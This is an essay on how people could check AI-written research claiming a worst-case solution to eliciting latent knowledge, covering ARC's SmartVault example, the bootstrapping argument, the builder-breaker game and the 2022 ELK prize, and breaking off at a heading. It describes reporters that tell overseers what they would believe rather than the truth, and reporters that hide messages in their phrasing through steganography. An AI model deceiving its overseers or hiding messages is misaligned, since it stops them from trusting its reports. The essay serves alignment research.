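# Checking AI-Produced Research on Eliciting Latent Knowledge in the Worst Case

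## Eliciting latent knowledge and the plan to let AI systems solve it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot observe. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They asked for an unusually strong solution, which they did not have themselves: a training strategy that works however learning has shaped the system's internal workings.

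Other researchers have suggested that people may not need to find that strategy themselves. If imperfect methods can keep the first roughly human-level AI systems honest enough to be useful, those systems could do the remaining research. Someone would then have to decide whether their research is correct.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. It is too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. People look at these forecasts and judge whether the diamond seems safe. Developers train another model to imitate these judgments, and the SmartVault then searches through many action sequences for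 one whose forecast that model scores highly.

Some high-scoring sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others swap in a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. The footage looks the same either way, so the scores are the same. Extra cameras help until the search finds a plan that defeats all of them. ARC disliked that this leads owners to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

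Yet the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, because a correct forecast of the footage depends on whether the plan disables the camera. In this sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. ARC's idea is to add a second component, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter is honest, people could reject every plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering worked.

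An obvious way to train the reporter is to collect scenarios simple enough for people to be sure what happened, for instance because a weak AI was running the vault and any tampering was blatant. Developers label these scenarios with the right answers, train the reporter to reproduce the labels, and hope that it keeps answering honestly in cases where people cannot tell what happened.

Christiano and colleagues describe two quite different reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, which is a network of variables with arrows that show which variables depend on which. Given some observations, one can use the net to calculate how probable each value of a variable is.

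The *direct translator* is the reporter that people want. It converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the human's variables. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and works out whether they are in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The *human simulator* uses only the footage, the actions and the forecast footage, and calculates what a person who saw them would believe. When that person would be fooled, the human simulator gives the wrong answer, even though the predictor contains the information needed for the right one.

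The training data does not distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. People wrote the labels, and each label records what a person believed after seeing the footage and the actions. The human simulator by definition reproduces that belief, while the direct translator reports what actually happened, and the developers deliberately chose cases in which the two match. Both reporters therefore score perfectly, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. When a labeller makes a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalized for the correct answer.

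Better labellers move the problem to harder questions without removing it. If AI-assisted experts write the labels, a reporter that simulates AI-assisted experts fits every label. Its answers differ from the direct translator's only on questions that nobody can label, which are the ones people wanted a reporter to answer.

Training might still produce the direct translator if that is simpler than imitating a person's whole way of reasoning. It should be simpler if the predictor has something like a "diamond" variable to look up, but the predictor may not have one. Its concepts may not line up with human ones, a problem called *ontology mismatch*. For example, humans might think in terms of solid objects while the predictor represents atoms. Or the predictor might forecast social events from principles about the spread of ideas that never refer to any individual's beliefs.

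A mismatch between the predictor's variables and human ones makes translation harder. The conversion to human variables may be long and complex, while simulating a person gets no harder, so past some point the human simulator is simpler than the translator. The mismatch also rules out one way of getting better labels. Even if people could adopt the predictor's model of the world and use it to work out what happened, they could not use it to answer a question about a diamond if the model contains no diamonds.

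Christiano and colleagues thought clean mismatches of the atoms-and-objects kind were useful as examples but not very likely. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which a model's internal workings resemble nothing a person would recognize as a concept. They pointed out that researchers already find much inside large language models that they cannot interpret. They were unsure whether mismatches account for 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty or 5%.

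### Why ARC asks for a worst-case solution

None of this shows that real predictors will have alien concepts or that training will produce human simulators, but ARC's standard doesn't depend on how likely either is. A *worst-case solution* has to work no matter how training shapes the system, so a training strategy fails if there is even one consistent scenario in which it produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. ARC calls such a scenario a *counterexample*, and tests proposals by looking for one. Christiano and colleagues fully expected real models to reason in messier ways than a Bayes net, but a predictor that works like one is logically and physically possible, so a strategy that fails on it doesn't meet ARC's standard.

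They are so demanding mainly because a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, before anyone has had time to develop another. The clearest case is methods that depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, which could stop working very quickly once systems surpass people in important domains. There may also be little warning, because present models may be too weak to show the failures that matter. Researchers would then be unable to study those failures until the danger was close, and fast progress in AI would leave them even less time. If a strategy kept working however far developers scaled up their models, nobody would have to notice when older methods stopped working.

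Christiano and colleagues also argue that the worst-case problem might turn out to be easier than finding a method that works in practice, because a researcher can consider and dismiss many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. This argument is weaker than the one from timing because it applies only if a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance of that at perhaps 50%.

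Good results on every available model do not establish that a proposed solution meets the standard, because a strategy that works on all present models but will fail on a later one passes the same tests as a strategy that will never fail.

### The bootstrapping argument

Some researchers working on the problem don't accept ARC's worst-case standard. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched the internal activations of language models for a signal of truth without using human labels. In a companion post about how this work could contribute to a wider plan for alignment, Burns (2022) described the problem as similar to ELK in many ways, but was happy to take a "non-worst-case" view of it and work by experiment. Burns suspected that a successful method would have to exploit convenient structure that trained networks often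 have but no theory guarantees.

This approach relied on a bet that a far more capable language model would represent the truth of a statement internally much as present models seem to, or that developers could easily adjust it to do so. In the discussion under the post, Burns put the probability at roughly 75 to 80%, and much of his confidence came from the possibility of adjusting the model. One commenter objected that a method built on incidental structure would break if developers trained a model against it. Burns answered that even such a method might give people something like a very capable and honest question-answering model, which would be useful for finding sturdier solutions.

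Christiano, one of the originators of the worst-case standard, also replied to the post and conceded a good deal. He did not think Burns had explained why truth should be easy to read out of a model that understands things people do not. But he thought it more likely than not that honest reporting is simpler for a model than the other ways of scoring well in training, at least for some time past human level. He thought it would take a far-fetched scenario for all of Burns's suggestions to fail. He focused on such failures as a choice of research method, and found it reasonable for others to deal with them if they ever came up.

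In 2022 Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems should finish the theory. He wanted to build a minimum viable product for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. This would be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. People might be unable to work out a complete solution unaided, and under this plan they would not have to. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need to reveal everything it knows, as long as what it reveals is sometimes helpful, so developers could build it before anyone had solved ELK.

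OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind a year later. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever was to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the idea more precise and argues for it. His "alignment MVP" is AI labor that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence directly, they could also build the research system first and use its help. But people might be able to build only the research system on their own, and need its help to build an aligned superintelligence.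 Carlsmith grants that the plan could still fail, because possibly no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough.

Put together and applied to ELK, these ideas give what one can call the bootstrapping argument:

1. Developers use an empirical method, one that works on the models they can test, to keep the first roughly human-level systems honest enough to be useful.
2. Those systems do the theoretical research that people have not finished, and produce a worst-case solution to ELK.
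3. People recognize a correct solution when they see one, and turn down the incorrect ones.
4. Developers apply the solution to stronger systems, on which the empirical method might have failed.

Leike comes closest to endorsing the whole plan, but for alignment research in general and without mentioning a worst-case solution. Burns defends the empirical method, but says only that the models it produces would help with later research. Christiano's reply to Burns is only about how long such a method might last. The ARC report mentions the hope that weaker AI systems could reach a stable outcome by "solving alignment themselves", but Christiano and colleagues attribute that hope to people who are generally optimistic about alignment. Christiano and colleagues themselves planned to have the solution ready beforehand.

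### Recognizing a correct solution

The argument depends heavily on its third step. If the early systems never find a solution, people at least know that they do not have one. But if reviewers accept a wrong solution, developers will confidently use it on stronger systems, and when ELK fails, everything typically looks fine to the people watching.

Keeping the early systems honest does not solve this problem, because an honest system that has made a mistake will still report that its solution is correct. Asking the system gives people at most its opinion, and a roughly human-level researcher, human or AI, can be wrong about a hard theoretical question.

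Leike acknowledged that the plan depended on this step, saying that existing training techniques might be enough if people can recognize a good alignment proposal, possibly with the help of AI systems they trust. He was optimistic about this, telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluating is easier than generating for many tasks, including alignment research. He also observed that people who could not evaluate an AI system's proposals would have the same trouble with proposals from human researchers. That is a fair point, since the difficulty would remain if people did all the research by hand, but it does not make a wrong solution easier to spot.

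Christiano, commenting on Leike's proposal, called it extremely important to build AI systems that help with alignment, but he listed overseeing their work among the ways delegation could fail. Oversight might be very hard, he said, because it is hard to tell what counts as progress. He proposed that people do a good deal of alignment research themselves so that they know what to look for. Christiano and colleagues had already argued similarly that, even if AI systems end up finishing the job, working on ELK in advance puts people in a better position to delegate the rest.

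How hard it is to recognize a good solution will depend on the kind of research the AI systems produce. Carlsmith expects people to do reasonably well with research that they can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He is more worried about what he calls *conceptual research*, where these methods help little and reviewers have to rely on thinking the matter through. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in the sciences. Work on worst-case ELK is fairly conceptual, since it concerns models that nobody has built yet and a notion of "knowing" that ARC did not formally define.

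Carlsmith separates the problem of evaluation from the problem of scheming, in which an AI system deliberately works against its overseers, for instance by sabotaging its research or withholding its best ideas. He addresses evaluation first and sets scheming aside. The discussion below does the same throughout, assuming AI systems that can make mistakes but do not sabotage the work. Such systems can still produce persuasive mistakes. If developers train a research system on reviewers' approval, they reward solutions that look right to a reviewer, just as the SmartVault's labels reward answers that look right to a person watching the footage.

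## What a claimed solution asserts, and which parts can be checked

Before checking an AI-written solution to worst-case ELK, a reviewer has to work out exactly what it asserts. According to Christiano and colleagues, a solution must modify an ordinary way of training a model so that the trained model can also answer questions in natural language. The modified version should need a similar amount of computation to train and should run in similar time. The model should do its original job about as well as before when nobody asks it a question, and it should never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

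A worst-case solution has to achieve this however training shapes the predictor, so its central claim has roughly this form:

> For every predictor *M* in a class *P*, every situation *x* and every question *q* in scope, the training strategy *T* yields a reporter that outputs *M*'s latent knowledge about *q* in *x*, with little extra compute.

One counterexample refutes a claim of this form, but no finite number of successes can confirm it, because *P* contains infinitely many predictors. For example, a strategy that penalizes complicated reporters works only while the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. If the translator becomes more complex than the simulator only in predictors ten times larger than any in existence, every experiment on existing predictors will succeed even though the claim is false.

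A reviewer also can't expect a computer to check every possible input. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal about deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on all its inputs. The problem is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. It is undecidable for architectures that can run any computer program, which means no method always gives the right answer. These results are about procedures that would have to work for every system, so they don't rule out a proof that one particular strategy works. Similarly, people can prove that a particular program will stop even though no procedure can decide this for all programs.

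Mathematicians often prove "for every" statements, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which covers infinitely many equations. They had agreed on what that theorem stated for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so reviewers only had to decide whether his proof was correct. An AI system that claims to have solved ELK writes the theorem as well as the proof. It chooses *P*, the scope of the questions and the definition of "knows", so its proof could be correct even if the theorem doesn't solve ELK.

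Experimenters can fix their target in advance too. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to look for security vulnerabilities in code and to withhold the answer when the overseer appears not to know it. Experimenters who know where the vulnerabilities are can score a method by how much of the withheld information it recovers. The score is hard to dispute, but it covers only a few of the predictors in *P*.

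### The five claims

A claimed solution contains at least five separate claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true:

1. The definition of "knows" fits what people mean by the word.
2. *P* is broad enough to include every predictor that training might produce.
3. *T* works for everything in *P*.
4. Real training meets the assumptions of the argument.
5. The extra cost is small.

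Once someone has defined *T*, *P* and "knows" precisely, whether *T* works for everything in *P* is a mathematical question that a proof can settle. Experiments can only refute the claim that *T* works, by finding a predictor in *P* on which it fails.

A proof can establish what follows from a definition, but not that the definition fits an informal idea. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent a system's beliefs as a causal model, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. They define an honest answer as the value that the system's own model makes most probable, given what the system observes. They then consider training strategies that reward answers an evaluator judges correct and have no preference among equally capable systems. They prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere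 outside the training data, such a strategy may produce a system that reports what the evaluator would believe, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training.

A mathematician can check that proof without having an opinion about AI. Deciding whether the definition captures honesty is harder. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. They acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world.

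The only way to test a definition of "knows" is to apply it to cases and check whether the results seem right. Christiano and colleagues, who do not expect a formal definition before there is a solution, list some informal signs of knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model predicts well because of it. Another is that the model understands how people use the relevant words. They think people can recognize knowledge when all the signs are present, as when a predictor forecasts footage of a fake diamond because it has represented the swap. One clear case can therefore show that a definition is wrong. But a definition that passes every case anyone has thought of may still fail on others, so reviewers have to judge whether they have tried enough.

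Judging whether *P* is broad enough is harder still. An experiment can show that *P* is too narrow by finding a real model outside it, but nobody can list all the ways future training might shape a predictor. ARC assumes in most of its analysis that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues expected that a full solution would also have to handle predictors that keep learning while they run or that contain their own goal-directed processes. A proof that covered only Bayes nets would therefore be real progress, but not a worst-case solution.

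Christiano and colleagues ask only for narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already make sense to people and would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what had happened. If people think that "miasma" causes influenza and the AI models it in terms of viruses, the AI doesn't have to explain viruses, and a dubious answer about miasma wouldn't count as a failure. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety, because people can work out the harder questions later if AI systems keep them safe. A reviewer who disagrees could accept a proof about narrow questions and still reject the solution.

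Some papers narrow the scope much further. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that has to state, in natural language, the hidden variables behind its predictions, while a separate component estimates how probable each statement is. The design is meant to expose knowledge that the model can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that ELK is "not fully resolved". The claim would not cover a predictor with concepts that no sentence expresses, which is the kind that worried ARC most.

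Experiments are most useful for checking whether real training meets the assumptions. A proof might assume that labels contain no mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues do through most of their analysis, or that training finds the reporter with the best possible score, though real training may settle on a worse one. Researchers can measure how far present models depart from such assumptions and whether the departures matter, but they have to extrapolate to models that don't exist yet.

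The claim about extra computation is the easiest of the five to quantify. Developers can measure the extra computation on present models, and a proof can sometimes bound how fast it grows as models get larger. The claim matters because ELK might be much easier for someone with unlimited resources. AI assistants could perhaps do enough science to teach people everything the predictor knows. But Christiano and colleagues note that training such assistants might take far more computation than training the predictor, and they count that as a failure. They ask for a solution that needs "only a small amount more" computation but don't fix a percentage, so someone would still have to choose the threshold.

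All five claims have to be true for the solution to work. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only 59% sure that all five are true. In practice the doubts probably overlap, since someone who misunderstands what it means for a predictor to know something may also misjudge which predictors belong in *P*.

### Conceptual research and fuzzy tasks

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. He says Einstein's theory of relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough but would not count as conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could evaluate it through its mathematics and empirical predictions.

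By this standard, an ELK paper is only partly conceptual. The claim that *T* works throughout *P* is not conceptual if the paper states it precisely and proves it, but the definition of "knows" and the choice of *P* are, even if written in mathematical notation. Carlsmith counts formalizing concepts relevant to alignment as conceptual research, and lists ARC's original work on ELK as another example.

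He adds that tests help only if they are available by the time people need a verdict. Some conceptual work on alignment has become testable as AI systems have improved, and a worst-case solution could become testable too once predictors with alien concepts exist. But under the bootstrapping argument, people need the solution before they build such predictors, so those tests would come too late.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute draw a related distinction based on how well people can judge a task's result. A task is *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such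 as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, even if people can't write down exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has usually recovered from such mistakes because researchers keep testing and revising their ideas. They doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because developers who wrongly conclude that a system is safe might deploy it before anyone finds the error.

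This distinction helps separate the judgments that an ELK paper calls for. If a predictor has represented the theft in detail, whether it "knows" that the diamond is gone is a fuzzy question that people can probably answer reliably. Judging whether *P* includes every predictor that training might produce looks much more like a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Reviewers will tend to think of predictors that resemble the models they have studied, and if they all do, they will all overlook the same cases.

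### Do experiments avoid the problem?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, thought it understated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. He had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Wentworth believed the lower figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical disappeared from the gap between the cells and assuming reabsorption removed it, though he thought most of it drifted away instead.

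Repeating the experiments would not reveal this mistake, because both numbers would come out the same again. Wentworth imagined a researcher who trusts only empirical tests and eventually concludes that biology is messy and results depend on the method. To do better, someone has to suspect that one experiment does not measure what the experimenters think it does, an assumption they may not have noticed making. Wentworth expected that some empirical alignment research had the same flaw, though he could not say in advance which.

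Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that his category was about evaluation. It may take insight to suspect that the chemical drifts away, he said, but if an AI system suggested the idea, researchers could plausibly find a way to test it.

Wentworth was not persuaded. He often wants to know whether an analysis is missing some key idea. If an AI system names one, he can usually check that it is right, but he has no way to verify an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that, if the AI system is not deliberately holding back, this was much like getting good suggestions from AI in other fields, such as ideas for a new network architecture that trains more efficiently.

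Carlsmith's comparison seems right for many purposes. An AI system that overlooks the best architecture may still suggest one that is better than current ones, and people can measure the improvement. But a worst-case solution to ELK fails if it overlooks even one kind of predictor. The claim that *P* is broad enough means that nothing important is missing, which is what Wentworth could not verify.

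### An example

Suppose that an AI research system submits a paper on ELK. The paper is fictional, but its strategy is one that Christiano and colleagues considered. It relies on the order in which the predictor works things out. The forecast footage comes last, and the human simulator needs it in order to calculate what a person watching would believe. The direct translator can often stop earlier, at the variables that represent the diamond itself. The paper therefore proposes to penalize reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation, by training the reporter to minimize this sum:

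> error on the labelled questions + *a* × (computation the predictor needs to reach the variables that the reporter reads) + *b* × (computation the reporter does itself)

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers that set the size of the penalties. Without the last term, a reporter could read only the earliest variables and redo the rest of the predictor's computation. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, the choice between them depends on the penalties.

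In one of ARC's scenarios, a robber tampers with the camera, steals the diamond and leaves behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens. The human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the footage will reveal the theft, so it receives a larger penalty. Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not exclude this strategy of favoring reporters that read early variables, because it covers only strategies that do not favor one equally capable system over another.

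The paper's claims fall into the five kinds like this:

| Kind of claim | What the fictional paper asserts | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "knows" | A predictor knows a fact if one of its variables represents the fact and affects the forecast | Judgment, by trying the definition on cases |
| Breadth of *P* | Every predictor computes its variables in a fixed order, with the footage last | Mostly judgment, though an experiment could find a model that does not fit |
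| *T* works throughout *P* | For every such predictor, the direct translator has the lowest total | Proof, or refutation by one counterexample |
| Real training meets the assumptions | The labels contain no mistakes, and training finds the reporter with the lowest total | Experiment on present models, judgment about later ones |
| Small cost | The reporter adds at most 5% to the computing bill | Measurement on present models, and possibly a proof of how the cost grows |

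Christiano and colleagues found, without running an experiment, that the direct translator does not always have the lowest total. When each further step of the predictor's work takes a lot of computation, a reporter does best to answer as early as it can. An honest reporter must find an argument that the diamond will be there before it says the diamond is safe, but a dishonest one needs only an argument that *either* the diamond will be there *or* people will believe that it is, which it may find sooner.

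Suppose a very competent robber first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, nobody will believe the diamond was stolen, whether or not the robber goes on to steal it. The dishonest reporter can therefore answer immediately that the diamond is safe, without working out whether the theft will happen. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training without causing errors on the labelled questions, training can favor the dishonest reporter.

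The AI system might respond by restricting *P* to predictors that work out what happens before they work out what people will believe. The revised theorem could well be true, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, would then accept a correct proof of it. But a predictor that works in the other order would still defeat the strategy. The revised paper doesn't cover such predictors, so reviewers would have to judge whether training could produce one.

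## Testing a proposal by searching for counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues found the flaw in the fictional paper's strategy, that a robber could rig the camera first, using a method they describe as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a *breaker* looks for a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one. They rely on the game roughly as mathematicians rely on proof and other scientists rely on experiment. One person can play both sides. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes alternating between inventing an algorithm and inventing a plausible story about how it fails.

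### The builder–breaker game

A round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works internally and how people interpret what they see.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in this test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
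5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This may mean asking for more details and finding a contradiction in them, or arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to come up with another test case. If the breaker succeeds, the builder needs a new strategy, but can often revise the description of the good reporter first.

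The first counterexample defeats the plan of labelling only easy cases, because the human simulator fits every label. The builder might then suggest that a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and write the labels afterwards. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone exploited those, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the label wrong, so the old counterexample no longer works.

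The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics people don't know, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The predictor may model that attack accurately, so the breaker has found another counterexample.

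Some bad reporters are too artificial to count as counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues set aside examples like a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". They expected ordinary training techniques to prevent such reporters.

A wrong answer isn't enough for the breaker to win either, since a reporter can't report what the predictor doesn't know. The breaker has to show three things:

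- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- **The answer is clearly wrong.** The question is usually about something concrete, and the situation is not a borderline case. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. It is much less clear what to say if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years.
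- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened.

ARC has no formal test for any of these, and Christiano and colleagues say that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They accepted this because every strategy they knew of failed in cases that nobody would dispute. They expected arguments about whether a model "really knew" something to begin only once proposals were much better. This is a problem for someone reviewing an AI-written solution, because the criteria are hardest to apply to a proposal that is nearly right.

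### How precise each step has to be

A round usually starts with a rough idea that could lead to many training strategies. The breaker first tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is hard, the builder fills in details, which give the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues rarely needed to describe a strategy or a counterexample in full before they felt sure who would win.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" lets a player leave a step vague, provided the player can always make it more precise if someone asks. The report compares this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalize it. If a player can't make a vague counterexample precise, the report treats that as a sign of trusting intuition too far.

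In *My research methodology*, Christiano tests a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the footage as well as an incomprehensible one would. Christiano imagines an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. To match its predictions, a model that people could use would need all the facts about atoms. Facts about how atoms make up diamonds or people would then make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. The resulting model couldn't tell people where the diamond was.

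When Christiano looked at the story more closely, he found that it was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the proposal soon faced the same difficulty again, because an AI that reasons more roughly about parts of the world could still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or just alien.

A reviewer who accepted the first version of the story would have rejected the proposal for a bad reason, and one who stopped after finding the contradiction would have kept a proposal that fails. It therefore seems wise, when reviewing an AI-written paper, to ask for a precise version of whichever step decides the outcome, even if that step is the reviewer's own objection.

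### An exchange from the ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new ELK strategies. Its account of the results groups the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. In one group, proposals and counterexamples alternate for several rounds.

These entries grew out of a simpler idea, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same. The human simulator wouldn't earn this reward, because it gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, even if different things are really happening. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers too, by treating the predictor's state as a random number and using it to pick any situation that a person would consider compatible with the footage.

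Several entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful answers instead. A second AI reads the reporter's answers and uses them in a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state or predicting later observations. The better the second AI does, the higher the reporter scores. An accurate description of events should help with such a task much more than random answers would.

The strategy rewards usefulness rather than honesty, so the reviewer has to judge whether honest answers are the most useful ones. ARC had told entrants to expect this kind of attack, in which the breaker assumes that training produces exactly what it rewards.

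The breaker points out that the reporter can hide information in its phrasing, a technique called steganography. Suppose the reporter has eight interchangeable ways of saying that the diamond is safe. Its choice among them can convey three bits of information, whether or not the diamond is safe. A thousand answers can therefore convey 3,000 bits about the predictor's state, which the second AI can read once it learns the code.

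A dishonest reporter can also be more useful than an honest one, because it can hide information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about, where no label will contradict it. If the true answer to such a question is "no" 99 times out of 100, an honest answer conveys about 0.08 bits on average, while a "yes" or "no" chosen to carry a message can convey a full bit.

The reviewer must then decide whether the counterexample needs any special assumption about the world. ARC thought it did not, because such channels are essentially always available. Proposals that failed this way received only an honorable mention.

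The builder can respond by restricting the answers. Developers could remove differences in phrasing or ask only questions with a few possible answers. They could also require the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter can't answer both that the thief came through the roof and that nobody has touched the roof. To send a message, the reporter would have to hide it in a full set of consistent answers, which might take far more computation. The reviewer has to check that the reporter has no easy way left to send hidden messages.

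The breaker then looks for facts that no observation settles. The reporter could say anything about the dark side of the moon without contradicting what it says about the vault. The builder can exclude questions about the moon, but footage from a camera that someone may have tampered with also leaves many relevant questions unanswered, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. People wanted to know the answer to that question, but the reporter can use its answer as part of the code and so answer falsely.

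The last judgment is the hardest because it depends on how much computation the reporter needs to hide a message in a consistent story. ARC was not sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently, but could imagine situations where it would be easy. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it. The strategy still fails ARC's worst-case standard if such situations are possible, but no one had proved that they are.

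### How ARC judged 197 proposals

Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), an entrant could win without a complete solution by proposing a strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would have to add something new to defeat it. The strategy had to handle all the difficulties listed in the rules at once. These included that the translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones might be arbitrarily complex, that the predictor might compute what people will believe before it computes what is true, and that there might be no way to discover tampering afterwards. An entrant could also argue that some of these difficulties were impossible or could not occur together.

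ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The rules had offered up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or could be broken only with another new idea.

The Alignment Research Center said that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered, though it gave no exact count. The groups it described cover about 90% of the entries. This is encouraging for anyone who expects many AI-written proposals, because one counterexample can refute many papers that look different.

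A reviewer can sometimes reject a proposal using a theorem instead of a new counterexample. ARC told entrants that better training data probably wouldn't be enough, and that a solution would need to look at a model's internal structure as well as its behavior. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues supports this advice. If a proposal claims to guarantee honesty through feedback on behavior alone, a reviewer can reject it after checking that the theorem's assumptions apply.

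Deciding whether a counterexample was new was often harder. ARC admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly inconsistent standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes that it had no time to correct. For example, some entrants proposed penalizing reporters for reading too many of the predictor's variables. The counterexample to this proposal had the same structure as one ARC had already published but was technically different, so it was unclear whether these entries deserved a prize. Most had other features that decided the question.

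The contest also got harder as it went on, because entrants had to answer any new counterexample that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had posted in the comments. The same kind of proposal might have done worse a month later. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that 8 of the 25 people in the first round shared $70,000.

One entrant disputed a verdict in the comments under the results. The entrant had proposed training a model to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and its correct answer. Developers could then answer a new question by choosing the answer that made the predictor's actual state most probable. The entrant hoped that mapping "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond would be simpler for the model than working out every situation in which a person would believe there was one.

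A judge told one entrant that ARC had grouped their proposal with those to make a reporter useful to a second AI. The entrant could not see how hidden messages would defeat it. After several long replies, the judge realized they had been looking at a different submission by the same person. The judge then agreed that the correct submission looked more promising than the versions that hidden messages defeat, but said it still needed a formal description. The judge also sketched another possible counterexample.

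The judges were leading specialists assessing short proposals in a format they had designed, and they still misread one. ARC published no figures on how often its judges agreed, so we can't tell how many such mistakes they made. The contest also didn't test whether they could recognize a correct solution, because as far as anyone knows, nobody submitted one.

### When the breaker is wrong

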